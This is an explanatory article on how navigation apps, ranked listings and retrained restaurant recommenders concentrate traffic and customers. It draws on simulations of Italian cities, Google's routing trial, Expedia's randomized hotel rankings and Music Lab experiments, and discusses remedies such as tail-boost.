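| Milan | 4% to 7% | 10% to 26% | 60% or 70% for Mapbox and Bing, 100% for the others |
| Rome | 10% to 14% | 26% to 34% | 20% to 70%, depending on the service |

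In light traffic, navigation usually reduced emissions, and more adoption reduced them further. In heavy traffic, the benefit often peaked and then faded as adoption grew. In Rome, four of the six services eventually pushed emissions above the level with no navigation, by 0.5% (TomTom's fastest routes) to 9.1% (Bing). In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom still cut emissions by 19% to 22% at full adoption. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the difference between the cities depends on their main roads. The services in Rome sent more cars to roads that were already busy, while in Milan they used several that had room.

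TomTom's eco-routing followed a similar pattern. A route that saves fuel for one car may not save fuel once thousands of cars take it.

To find out why the benefit fades, the researchers built a simple grid of streets. When all cars travelled between the same two points, higher adoption reduced route diversity but emissions kept falling. When a second stream of cars crossed the first, the fastest routes met in the middle and emissions stopped improving. Lower route diversity therefore causes the problem only if the routes also interfere with each other.

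Route diversity is a crude measure of concentration, because a road with one car counts as much as a road with a thousand. Part of the 14% fall could come from minor roads that lost only a few drivers. The share of emissions on main roads is better evidence, since these roads make up only about 6% of the network. Between half and full adoption, the Gini coefficient for emissions across road segments rose modestly in each city, by 0.02 to 0.03.

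Competition between apps would probably not spread the cars out. The services' routes overlapped by 76% on average, and mixing several services in one simulation gave similar results. The cause is shared preferences, as in the noodle-bar example.

The simulation has no feedback loop. The researchers requested routes for future dates, so the services used typical traffic and could not respond to jams in the simulated city. Cornacchia and colleagues think that repeated learning would make the concentration worse, and that their results are probably underestimates. The results could also be overestimates, because services with live data respond to jams. *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) simulates such dynamic routing and finds that traffic improves when 30% to 60% of users follow it. Its model treats congestion like an infection, which spreads least between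 roads at 40% adoption. Very high adoption may therefore still have disadvantages when services use live data.

### Why side streets can still get busier

Even if navigation moves traffic towards main roads overall, residents of some side streets can be right that their traffic has risen sharply. Suppose a city has 100 side streets with 20 cars an hour each, or 2,000 in total. If routing halves the traffic on 95 of them but sends 100 cars an hour down each of the other five, the total falls to 1,450, while those five streets have five times as much traffic as before.

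The Italian simulations also leave out the conditions behind some of the complaints, because they use typical traffic without accidents or roadworks. Leonia's mayor described a surge when the bridge jammed, and the Palo Alto cars appeared after a restriction on another street. When a main road is blocked, a side street may be the fastest route, and the service can recommend it to everyone at once. The Italian cities also limit traffic in some zones, and the services' routes already respect those limits.

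Whether apps concentrate or spread traffic in a given city also depends partly on how people would drive without them. In the simulation, apps pull traffic out of side streets, but the simulated drivers without an app take randomly altered routes, which can lead them onto many minor roads. Real drivers without an app may stick to the main roads they know, in which case an app could push traffic into side streets. Planetizen (2018) describes the concern that apps undo the cues planners built into streets to guide drivers. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022) concludes that navigation apps spread congestion through the network during the 2010s.

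### What Google has measured

Google's first study estimated the benefit to its own users. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated a day in Salt Lake City in December 2020. They started with routes people had taken, then gave a random group of cars the fastest route according to simulated speeds, which they updated every ten minutes. The group's size matched the use of Google Maps. These cars saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their CO₂ emissions on average. Cars whose route changed saved 12.5% and 3.4%.

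The savings cover only the cars that received new routes. The study does not report whether other drivers gained or lost time, so it doesn't show whether traffic improved overall. The pandemic had also reduced congestion, and Arora and colleagues expected larger savings once traffic returned. The results for Rome suggest that those larger savings may not appear if most drivers follow the same service.

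Google's later experiment took place on real roads and measured speeds for all drivers on them. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month trial in ten large US cities. In each city, Google selected about 100 congested road segments and made its algorithm prefer alternatives that avoided them, as long as those routes had similar travel times and used similar types of road. The change affected under 2% of observed trips.

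Google switched the whole city between the new and the normal routing on alternating days. Randomizing individual trips would have made the measured effect too small, because moving one car off a jammed road also helps the cars that stay, including those in the comparison group. Cornacchia and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they compare guided and unguided cars on the same simulated roads.

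Speeds rose by about 2% on the target segments, and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the busiest times. A 0.35% gain saves a driver only about four seconds on a 20-minute trip, but Arora and Kreidieh estimate that it could cut emissions by thousands of tonnes per city per year. The result fits Pigou's example, where moving the first few drivers does the most good. It is also evidence of performative power, since Google chose certain roads and measurably changed the traffic on them.

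Google's engineers picked the target segments from historical congestion patterns. The algorithm determined which roads received the cars, within the limits on travel time and road type. Arora and Kreidieh describe no role for city governments or residents in either choice. In Atlanta, the new routing moved cars off a central highway and spread them over more roads, mostly around the edge of the region.

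The study measured traffic volume, speed and fuel use on the roads that gained traffic. Arora and Kreidieh report that the outlying roads kept higher average speeds and lower emissions even with more cars. But their speed estimate for affected roads combines roads that gained traffic with roads that lost it, so traffic may have slowed on some of them despite the average gain of 0.35%. They report nothing about noise, crashes or how easily people could cross the street. Faster traffic is good for drivers but may be worse for people who live beside a road that now has more cars.

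Daily switching measures the immediate effect well, but it also gives people little time to change their habits before the routing switches back. If a permanently faster highway attracted new drivers, part of the gain would disappear, and this trial would not detect that loss.

### What a city should measure

A city needs to start measuring traffic before a routing change, because it can't collect the earlier counts afterwards. The same measurements also work for a street closure, a redesign or an operator's new rule.

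| Measurement | Where to take it | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle counts every five minutes | Target roads, likely receiving roads and similar roads elsewhere | Diverted traffic and rapid swings |
| Vehicles that pass through without stopping | All entrances and exits of a neighbourhood | Cut-through traffic |
| Speeds and travel times | The same roads as the counts | Congestion that has moved, and speeding |
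| Crashes, noise, walking and cycling | Receiving roads especially | Costs to residents |
| Routing rules and recommended routes, with dates | The operator's records | The cause of a change |

Hourly counts can hide the swings in the two-road example. If each period lasts 15 minutes, each road carries 1,000 cars in two of the four periods and none in the other two. The hourly total is 2,000 on both roads, so traffic looks balanced.

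The similar roads elsewhere help separate the effect of the routing change from everything else that affects traffic. Suppose a side street goes from 40 cars an hour to 70, while comparable streets in another district go from 40 to 50. The best estimate of the diverted traffic is then 20 cars an hour, the increase of 30 minus the increase of 10 elsewhere. As with the five cafés, the city should settle the list of roads before measuring.

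Before the change, a city can also check how many alternative routes its road network offers. *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025) provides a measure of this and an online map of the cities it covers. Its simulations suggest that adjusting speed limits on the roads that attract most traffic can increase route diversity without making travel less efficient. A city could also publish its street capacities for routing agents to use.

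Some cities already measure traffic on the roads around a street project. The City of Boston used Waze data to track travel times on Centre Street and its side streets before, during and after a redesign, and checked how often Waze would have sent drivers off the main street. The City of Philadelphia's *Washington Avenue Year 2 Evaluation* (2024) covers vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian volumes as well as speeds and travel times. One of the project's goals was to avoid disrupting parallel roads. The result for speeding was mixed after one year and positive after two, so stopping the evaluation after one year would have led to a different conclusion.

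Detecting small effects takes a lot of data. If traffic on one street varies by about 10% from day to day, comparing 20 days before a change with 20 days after gives a standard error of about 3%. An effect of 2%, like the one on Google's target segments, would be too small to distinguish from that variation. Detecting it on one street would take around 200 days on each side, though pooling data from many streets can reduce that number. If an operator cooperates, turning the change on and off on alternate days is better than a single before-and-after comparison, because the seasons and roadworks then affect both kinds of day.

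Counts of cut-through traffic would have been especially useful in Leonia. A city can record number plates at the edge of a neighbourhood and count the cars that leave within a few minutes of entering. These counts don't show which drivers followed an app, so the city also needs the operator's data on recommended routes. For a self-driving fleet, it should ask for the times of any restrictions and the number of empty cars. Palo Alto could have used those records to check whether the surge on South Court began and ended with Waymo's restriction, and whether the cars were empty.

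## Separating the effect of rank from the quality of the product

Google could measure what its routing did to traffic because it could switch the change on and off. Businesses on a ranked list can rarely run such a test. Suppose the first hotel on a booking site sells four times as many rooms as the tenth. Guests may book it because it comes first, or the site may have put it first because guests like it, and the sales data fit both explanations. Adjusting for price and star rating isn't enough to separate them, because the site may also rank hotels by past clicks and bookings and by what it knows about each customer. An outside analyst can't see most of that.

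A site can separate the effect of rank from the quality of the hotels by shuffling the list for some customers. Good and bad hotels are then equally likely to come first, so over many shuffled lists, any extra clicks or bookings in first position must come from the position itself.

### Hotels in random order

The travel site Expedia released data from an experiment covering 166,036 hotel searches from November 2012 to June 2013. Customers saw the hotels in random order in about a third of the searches and in Expedia's normal ranking in the rest. Ursu (2016) used these data in *The Power of Rankings* to measure the effect of rank.

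On the shuffled lists, hotels in the first five places had a click rate about six percentage points higher than hotels below the twentieth. For comparison, the average hotel got a click in only about 4% of searches. But once someone had opened a hotel's page, its place on the list made no measurable difference to whether they booked it, so rank affected bookings only by changing which hotels people examined.

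In Expedia's normal lists, unlike the shuffled ones, hotels near the top also received more bookings per click. Comparing the two shows that this happened because better hotels were placed near the top. An analyst with only the normal lists might wrongly conclude that a high rank makes people more willing to book a hotel they have already examined.

The published version of *The Power of Rankings* estimates the average effect of one position at $1.92. Customers behaved as if the effort of examining a hotel one place lower cost them that much more. The figure isn't what a hotel would pay to move up. Some earlier estimates made without random rankings were far higher, up to $35.

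Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and it oversampled those that ended in a booking. The results therefore describe people interested enough to open a hotel's page, and nobody can use these data to compare total bookings from the two rankings.

Researchers also disagree about whether people click near the top to save effort or because they expect the best hotels to be there. Ursu tried to separate these explanations using advertisements for unnamed discount hotels, which Expedia often placed in the fifth position and a few others. An advertisement pushes the hotels below it down the page without changing their order. People clicked less on the hotels that were pushed down, which Ursu takes as evidence that effort is the cause. However, people who judge hotels by their place on the page, rather than by their order among the hotels, would also click less.

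Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, tested expectations directly in a laboratory. They told some participants that the order of the products was random and left others to guess. Expectations accounted for a major part of the effect of rank. In a second study, they first showed participants a helpful ranking and then switched to a random one without telling them. Participants kept favouring the products in the top places for several rounds.

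How much harm an operator can do by changing a ranking depends partly on why rank affects people's choices. Fong and colleagues considered a platform that moves the two worst products for the consumer to the top. A model that attributes the whole effect of rank to effort predicts that consumers lose 3.3% of their surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay. A model in which people learn to distrust the top places predicts a loss of 0.84%. Someone who sees only one answer from an assistant has less to compare it with and might take longer to learn that distrust.

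### When an agent reads the list

On the shuffled lists, people typically saw about 26 hotels and opened one. A software agent could open all 26, and if it judges each hotel by its page, the order of the list should not affect its choice. We then learn little from the $1.92 figure, since opening another page takes the agent almost no effort. This assumes that the agent doesn't favor certain positions, which needs separate testing.

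Rank matters more when an agent returns only one option. Suppose two hotels are equally good, and 8% of the people who examine either one book it. If 600 out of 1,000 customers examine the first hotel and 400 examine the second, the hotels get 48 and 32 bookings. If an agent shows all 1,000 customers only the first hotel, that hotel gets 80 bookings and the second gets none.

Many assistants could do both by examining a long list and then naming one place. The order of the list might then matter very little, and the choice might depend almost entirely on the agent's own judgement. If that judgement is the same for every user, a small difference in the agent's scores can send all the customers to one hotel. This corresponds to a very large g in the two-café model.

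### Parallel song markets

Expedia's shuffled lists measure the effect of rank at one moment. They can't show how a lead builds, because shuffling each list breaks the link between past popularity and exposure. In the Music Lab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let leads build and ran the same market several times (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*). The 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

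Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers used their downloads to measure each song's quality, meaning its appeal to people who couldn't see what others had chosen. They randomly divided the other participants among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

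The researchers ran this design twice. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in a different random order for each person, so popular songs had no advantage in position. In the second, participants who were shown download counts saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

In both experiments, all eight worlds had a higher Gini coefficient than the market without counts. Visible counts therefore concentrated downloads even when popularity didn't affect position. Inequality was even higher in the second experiment. Ranking by popularity probably caused much of that increase, although the change from a grid to a column may also have contributed.

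Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability by comparing each song's share of downloads across every pair of worlds. If a song had 4% of downloads in one world and 1% in another, the difference for that pair was three percentage points. The average difference was larger when download counts were visible, and larger still when the list was also in order of popularity. No extra information about the songs could remove this variation, because every world had the same songs and similar participants.

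The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. An early lead could therefore matter a great deal for a restaurant of average quality. Salganik and Watts (2009) later found similar results with a very different group of participants. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, because the original experiment had no marketing and participants couldn't discuss the songs.

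### Recovering from a false start

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' true popularity, so that the least popular appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered, so the inversion did not last for the market as a whole.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Many people follow the crowd, but enough others resist and choose what is best. Their choices make the better option look more popular, which gives the next people a reason to choose it too.

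The two-café model has the same property. When 80% of customers follow the fleet, the better café cannot recover from a 60/40 deficit. When only 40% follow it and nothing else changes, the better café takes the lead in the second week and settles at about 70% of customers. Recovery therefore depends both on how many people choose for themselves and on how much better the trailing option is. Waiting to recover is also harder for a restaurant than for a song, because the restaurant has to pay rent in the meantime.

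*Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on a social news site, in which one randomly assigned positive vote raised final ratings by 25%. It also cites experiments on crowdfunding, ratings and petition platforms, where a small early success led to more success but further help had diminishing returns.

On most platforms, an upvote both signals approval and gives an item more exposure by raising its rank. Wachs and colleagues tried to separate these two effects on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They gave some of 22,856 users one or two anonymous upvotes on a new question. Within four weeks, users who received these upvotes were 6.3% more likely than the others to ask another question and 12.9% more likely to answer someone else's. The vote itself accounted for most of the effect on asking.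 Much of the effect on answering came from the question's higher rank, which brought it more views and made it more likely to get an answer. A second upvote had no additional effect.

These outcomes concern the people who posted the questions, so they don't measure how votes affect customers. But they show why an operator testing star ratings or "popular" labels should keep the rank fixed. Otherwise it can't tell whether customers responded to the label or the position.

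### Popularity and new products

Music Lab used a fixed set of songs, but restaurants change their menus in response to what sells. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which the participants also made the products. Each of 1,008 people saw up to 12 small black-and-white images, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels, and added the result to the market. They aimed to make an image that later participants would choose. The researchers ran 128 separate markets for 60 rounds, and in half of them they showed participants how often each image had been chosen.

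Visible popularity made the images less varied and slowed the development of new ones. The Gini coefficient for how often people chose each image was 0.69 with popularity information and 0.61 without it. When people could see popularity, they were less likely to turn an image into something fundamentally different and more likely to extend a pattern it already had.

For the first 48 rounds, independent raters found the images in the popularity markets less attractive and less creative. In the last 12 rounds the difference shrank, and there is weak evidence that it reversed. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that big changes help when most images are poor, but that copying popular images protects good designs once they exist.

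The experiment suggests a harm that visit counts cannot measure. If a fleet rewards whatever is already popular, owners may copy the leading restaurant, and the range of food may narrow even if customers remain evenly spread. However, a street of restaurants is very different from a market in tiny drawings, and a chef has more to lose from a failed idea.

### Ranking for revenue

One might expect an operator that earns a commission on each booking to promote expensive hotels. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2021) used the Expedia data to examine how much customers would lose if such an operator ranked hotels to maximise its own revenue.

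The answer depends on which hotels gain most from a higher place. On the shuffled lists, moving up one place raised a hotel's chance of a booking by 0.008 percentage points on average. Moving from the middle of the list to the top raised it by about 0.1 points, more than a third of the average booking rate of 0.27%. Cheap hotels gained much more than expensive ones. With other features equal, moving up one place added 0.013 points for a hotel at the 10th percentile of price and about 0.0025 points for one at the 90th.

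Suppose those two hotels cost $80 and $300 a night, and the operator takes 15% of each one-night booking. Over 100,000 searches, moving the cheap hotel up one place brings 13 more bookings and $156 in commission. Moving the expensive one up brings 2.5 more bookings and about $113. The operator therefore gains more by moving the cheap hotel up, even though it earns less on each booking there.

Hotels that customers found more appealing overall also gained more from moving up. Greminger then built a model of how people scroll, click and book, and simulated rankings designed to maximise revenue, bookings or consumer welfare. Each ranking improved all three outcomes compared with both the random order and Expedia's own ranking. The choice between them made fairly little difference to customers.

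Other researchers have found larger conflicts in the same data. Compiani (2023) reports that maximising immediate revenue means favouring high-margin products, which works against consumers' interests. Ursu's later analysis of four destinations found that ranking hotels by their value to customers reduced revenue substantially in one destination and slightly in two, but increased it substantially in the fourth. Greminger attributes the disagreement partly to the models. The earlier models assume that shoppers see the whole list from the start. In Greminger's model, shoppers find hotels by scrolling and may leave before they reach the good ones, so a ranking that starts with expensive, unappealing hotels loses bookings.

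There is more agreement that a different ranking could have raised both revenue and consumer surplus on Expedia, as Compiani's proposed ranking also did. The published version of Compiani's study, *Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings*, recommends promoting products that are better than they look on the list, since customers would otherwise overlook them.

These results are reassuring about commissions but cover only part of an operator's incentives. Greminger leaves out revenue from sponsored places, and an operator that charges hotels for prominence may earn more from a poor hotel that pays than from a good one that doesn't. The result also depends on customers being able to refuse. If an agent completes the purchase without showing alternatives, fewer customers may walk away from a bad choice, and the operator has less reason to avoid making one.

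A ranking can also change prices. Expedia's algorithm tends to move hotels down the list when they raise their prices. Eisfeld simulated how hotels would respond and found that the algorithm intensified competition compared with a random order. Prices were €1.89 lower on average, which helped customers and reduced hotels' profits.

### Shared and personal rankings when places fill up

So far, a better ranking has meant that more people find a good hotel. That is possible only if the good hotel has rooms. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, compare a market with unlimited supply to one in which each item can serve only one person. They define a person's value for an item as

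(1 − ρ) × quality + ρ × fit

A product's quality is the same for everyone, but its fit depends on each person's tastes, and ρ measures how much those tastes differ. A personalised recommendation reveals both quality and fit, while a shared ranking reveals only quality.

With unlimited supply, shared rankings and personalised recommendations both help. If tastes are similar, a shared ranking provides most of the benefit, because the same item is best for nearly everyone. Personalised recommendations add more as tastes diverge.

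With limited supply, the shared ranking has no effect on average welfare. Suppose restaurants A and B each have one free table, and Ann and Ben each want one. A's quality is worth 8 points to either of them, and B's is worth 6. Ann gets 3 more points at B because it suits her taste, and Ben gets 3 more at A because it suits his. With a shared ranking, whoever chooses first takes A. The total is 11 + 9 = 20 points if Ben goes first and 8 + 6 = 14 if Ann does. If each is equally likely to go first, the average total is 17, the same as if they chose at random. With personalised recommendations, Ann chooses B and Ben chooses A whoever goes first, so the total is always 20.

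In the model there are as many items as people, so every item is taken whatever the ranking, and a shared ranking only changes who gets the better ones. On real streets, the effect often depends on how full the restaurants are. On a quiet Tuesday, a shared ranking can send everyone to the better restaurant, while at eight on a Friday it may only decide who gets in and who has to go elsewhere.

The case for personalisation depends on the recommender knowing what suits each person, not only what is popular. Besbes and colleagues assume that the recommendation contains real information about what suits the person, though possibly with errors.

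Customers may not keep the gain either, because sellers can raise prices and take almost all of the extra value that better information creates if there are at least as many buyers as items. Buyers keep that value when there are more items than buyers, since competition then holds prices down. A fleet that matches diners well in a city short of tables could therefore mainly enrich restaurant owners.

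### Correcting click counts for position

An operator can remove much of the effect of rank from its data if it knows how much attention each position gets. In the simplest model, a person first examines a café with a probability that depends only on its position, then clicks on it with a probability that depends only on the café.

Suppose an assistant usually lists cafés X, Y and Z in that order. The operator shuffles a small share of the lists so that each café appears equally often in each position. Per 1,000 shuffled lists, the first position gets 100 clicks, the second 50 and the third 25. These differences must come from position, so the second position gets half as much attention as the first, and the third gets a quarter. Dividing each café's clicks in the unshuffled lists by 1, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on its position, gives the number of clicks it would have had in first place.

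| Café | Usual position | Clicks per 1,000 normal lists | Attention relative to first place | Corrected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Y | 2 | 60 | 0.5 | 120 |
| Z | 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 80 |

Y is the most appealing café, but X gets far more clicks. A system that ranks by raw clicks will keep X first, and X's clicks will keep seeming to justify that rank.

All six possible starting orders would confirm themselves, because a café can overtake the one above it only if it is more than twice as appealing, and none of these cafés is. If the system had started with Z first, X second and Y third, they would have received 80, 50 and 30 clicks, and Z, the least appealing, would have stayed on top. The uncorrected system counts clicks caused by exposure as evidence of quality, so collecting more clicks would only increase its confidence in the order it started with.

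Statisticians call the correction inverse propensity weighting. Its main drawback is noise, because counting each click in third place as four also multiplies chance errors by four. With 1,000 lists, Y's corrected lead over X is 20 clicks with a standard error of about 18, so it could easily be luck. With 10,000 lists, the lead is 200 with a standard error of about 58, which is fairly strong evidence that Y is better.

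The method fails for a café that never appears on the list, because dividing zero clicks by zero attention gives no estimate. If an assistant always names the same single café, the method fails for all the others. The operator has to show those cafés to some customers before it can estimate their quality.

The two-step model can also be wrong. If people trust the top result, as many participants in Fong and colleagues' experiments did, they may be more likely to click on a café they have examined when it is listed first. If the list displays visit counts, a popular café may also get extra clicks in every position, as popular songs did in Music Lab's randomly ordered grid. Correcting for position doesn't remove that advantage. To measure it, the operator would have to hide the counts from a random group of customers and compare their choices with everyone else's.

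## Simulating what retraining does to restaurants

Shuffling a list shows how rank affects clicks and bookings now, but measuring how years of retraining affect restaurants would require two copies of the same city that differ only in whether the recommender learns from the visits it causes. *The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026) points out that only the companies behind such services can currently observe the whole feedback loop, although EU law is beginning to give outside researchers access to platform data. For restaurants, the simulation by Weng and colleagues comes closest to this two-city comparison.

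### Three years of meals

The simulation starts from phone location data for October 2016 to March 2017. Weng and colleagues chose people with at least 200 recorded visits who ate out throughout those months. They drew equal numbers from four income groups, defined by the median income of the neighbourhood where each person's phone usually was at night. That gave them 4,000 residents each in the Boston, San Francisco and Detroit areas and 8,000 in the Chicago area.

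The simulation keeps the dates and lengths of all the residents' real trips and changes only where they eat. For each meal, it draws a search radius from the real distances residents travelled to places new to them. The recommender then ranks the venues within that radius of the resident's last stop. The six-month schedule of real trips repeats until about three years have passed.

The researchers track the venues that these residents visited in the first four months. Each area has between 8,946 and 21,852 of these venues. A venue counts as unvisited if no simulated resident has eaten there for three months. The researchers calculate the share of unvisited venues every week and average it over the last six months of the simulation.

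### Four ways to rank a restaurant

The four algorithms differ mainly in how much they rely on other people's visits. For a resident who eats mostly at one noodle bar, UR-POI ranks places by how often she has visited them, so it sends her back to the noodle bar. ItemKNN also suggests places that share many customers with the noodle bar. UserKNN ranks places by how often they are visited by the ten people whose visits are most similar to hers, including her. Markov uses only her last stop. If that was a café, it ranks places by how often people go there after visiting cafés in the same small area.

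| Algorithm | Unvisited in Boston, trained once | Unvisited in Boston, retrained weekly |
|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | 15.1% | 45.8% |
| ItemKNN | 5.1% | 21.0% |
| UserKNN | 19.3% | 61.8% |
| Markov | 12.0% | 47.1% |

### What the control isolates

The control also directs every meal, but it is trained only once and never on the results, so the difference between the two columns is the effect of retraining.

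When UserKNN was retrained in Boston, 61.8% of venues went unvisited, compared with 19.3% without retraining. Retraining therefore accounted for 42.5 percentage points, or 69% of the unvisited share. Across all four areas and algorithms, 21% to 71% of venues went unvisited with retraining and 5% to 30% without it, and retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the unvisited share.

These figures don't show how many restaurants would do better without the fleet, because the control also uses a recommender. Weng and colleagues don't report what share of venues went unvisited in residents' real visits. They did simulate Boston with a recommender that chose at random among the venues within reach, and only 3% of venues went unvisited. Distance, capacity and the small number of residents therefore explain little of the loss on their own.

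In Boston, the unvisited share levelled off within weeks in the control but kept rising over the three years with retraining, so a pilot lasting a month or two would miss much of the damage. The usual accuracy test would miss all of it, because it checks how well an algorithm trained on old visits predicts later ones that people made without its advice. The recommendations in that test don't change where anyone goes, so no restaurant can lose customers to them.

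### Where the losses gather

Food venues in quiet neighbourhoods were more likely to go unvisited. Weng and colleagues compared census tracts, areas of a few thousand people, by how many visits their food venues received per square kilometre at the start. A venue in a tract one standard deviation busier than another had 48% lower odds of going unvisited. If half the restaurants in an average tract went unvisited, about 34% would in a tract one standard deviation busier.

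Lower-income tracts also lost more, but the difference was much smaller. Compared with the same 50% baseline, a tract one standard deviation richer would have about 48% unvisited. This comparison controls for how busy the tracts were, so a poor, quiet neighbourhood has both disadvantages. Tracts farther from the centre and those with more family households lost less, and losses had no clear link with racial diversity.

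The likely reason is that restaurants in quiet areas start with very few visits in the log. A restaurant with only three customers can drop off the lists for good if it loses them, while losing three out of 200 barely affects a restaurant's rank.

### Why better mixing can leave more restaurants empty

Weng and colleagues also measured whom people share restaurants with. They calculate how a person's time at venues divides among people from the four income groups, then score segregation as

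S = 2/3 × (sum of the four differences from 25%)

A score of 0 means that a person splits their time evenly among the four groups, and 1 means that they meet only one group. Someone who spends 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of their time among the groups differs from an even share of 0.25 by 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, which gives a score of about 0.27. Boston residents' real visits have an average score of 0.291.

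UR-POI raised that average to 0.353, because people who keep returning to familiar places keep meeting the same kinds of people. It was also the most accurate of the four algorithms in every area, since people do this in real life. An operator choosing by accuracy alone would therefore pick the most segregating algorithm. ItemKNN stayed close to the real-life average at 0.283, while UserKNN and Markov lowered segregation to 0.225 and 0.182.

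However, UserKNN also emptied the most venues in every area. UserKNN and Markov rely heavily on other people's visits, so they send residents of different neighbourhoods to the same places. Under these two algorithms, the overlap between people's visits was 4.4 to 6.2 times its real level. For example, if a rich district and a poor one have ten restaurants each, and a recommender sends everyone to the same five places downtown, diners from the two districts mix more, but the twenty neighbourhood restaurants lose their customers.

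A city can avoid that trade-off. Random choice produced the lowest segregation in Boston, 0.163, and left almost no venue unvisited. LightGCN, a neural network trained on which people visit which venues, is a more practical example. It matched UserKNN on segregation and left 17.8% of venues unvisited, compared with 61.8% for UserKNN, but it was less accurate. Segregation doesn't protect restaurants either, since UR-POI still left almost half of Boston's venues unvisited.

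### Moving quiet restaurants up the list

Weng and colleagues tested a remedy called tail-boost, which an operator can add to its existing recommender. It gives each venue a new score:

new score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × boost

The strength λ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (popularity alone decides, in favour of the least visited). The boost is calculated from 1 / log(2 + n), where n is the number of residents who visited the venue in the past four months. Before adding the two parts, the operator rescales each so that the lowest candidate venue gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

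Suppose restaurant A is the busiest candidate, with 98 visitors, and the quietest has one. Using natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.217 for A and 0.910 for the quietest, which rescale to 0 and 1. Restaurant B had eight visitors, so it gets 0.434, which rescales to

(0.434 − 0.217) / (0.910 − 0.217) = 0.313

If the recommender originally scored A at 0.9 and B at 0.7, the new scores are:

| Strength λ | Restaurant A | Restaurant B |
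|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.700 |
| 0.2 | 0.720 | 0.623 |
| 0.35 | 0.585 | 0.565 |
| 0.55 | 0.405 | 0.487 |

B overtakes A once λ passes about 0.39. Even with only eight visitors, B gets less than a third of the boost that the quietest restaurant gets, so most of the help goes to restaurants close to dropping out. The boost also shrinks as a restaurant gains visitors, which works against the popularity loop.

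Weng and colleagues then allowed accuracy to fall by up to 15% and used the strongest setting within that limit for each algorithm in Boston. The unvisited share fell by 54% with ItemKNN, 58% with UR-POI, 73% with Markov and 75% with UserKNN. With UserKNN, it fell from about 62% to about 15%. Segregation fell by 4% to 14% with three of the algorithms and rose by 1% with Markov. These figures come from one simulation per algorithm, but sets of five simulations at fixed strengths also showed large falls.

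A recommender's accuracy score is higher when it places the restaurant a person visited near the top of its list. Tail-boost is designed to move such places down, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The score doesn't measure whether people enjoyed their meals, and recommending an unfamiliar restaurant that a diner would have loved counts as a wrong prediction. The 15% budget could therefore overstate or understate how much diners lose.

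The researchers did check one possible drawback, that diners might end up in places where few people share their income level. For each person, they measured the share of that person's venues where people in the same income group accounted for at least half of the time spent by other visitors. Within the accuracy budget, that share fell by 7.9% with ItemKNN and rose with the other three.

Tail-boost changes both the order of the list and the gaps between scores, and smaller gaps spread people's choices over more of the list. To find out which change mattered, Weng and colleagues kept the new order but gave each position its original score. With both ItemKNN and UserKNN, the unvisited share fell at least as far as it had with both changes. An operator can therefore help quiet restaurants by moving them up the list, even if diners still favour the top as much as before.

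For some operators, changing the algorithm may reduce accuracy even less. Switching from UR-POI to ItemKNN lowered accuracy by 4% to 5% and reduced both segregation and the unvisited share in all four areas.

### Why matching past taste did little

A method called xQuAD roughly limits the promotion of quiet restaurants to people who like them, which might seem fairer than promoting them to everyone. It matches the share of less popular venues in each person's list to the share in their past visits. In Boston, its effect on the share of unvisited restaurants ranged from an 8.7% fall to a 0.9% rise.

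Most people have mainly visited popular places. A resident who made one visit in ten to less popular restaurants would get about two of them in a list of twenty, and thousands of such restaurants across the city would compete for those two slots. If the history includes visits that the fleet caused, the loop can also reduce the share that the method is meant to match.

Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach got somewhat better results from xQuAD in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*. They simulated fifty rounds of retraining on film, music and product data, and tested xQuAD alongside calibration, which also matches recommendations to the popularity of what each person chose before. The benefits lasted, but they were often modest and needed strong settings. Both methods could be weak on sparse data, where each person has tried only a tiny part of the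 catalogue. Restaurant visits are also sparse, which may be one reason xQuAD did so little in Boston.

### More variety for each diner, less for the city

Fleder and Hosanagar found a pattern in which each person's variety of products rises while overall variety falls, and the same can happen with restaurants. Suppose four people each eat four dinners a month at their own local restaurant, so each restaurant serves 25% of the dinners. The fleet then persuades all four to eat two of those dinners at the same noodle bar. Each person now visits two restaurants instead of one, but the noodle bar serves half of all the dinners, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from 2,500 to 3,125.

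Mauro and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of New York and Tokyo. They used 2012 and 2013 records from Foursquare, an app where people log the places they visit, with 1,083 users in each city. They trained seven recommenders on the New York data and simulated about three months of visits, retraining the recommenders weekly. At each step, a person either followed the recommender or chose alone, returning to a familiar place or exploring a new one. They varied the adoption rate from 0% to 100%.

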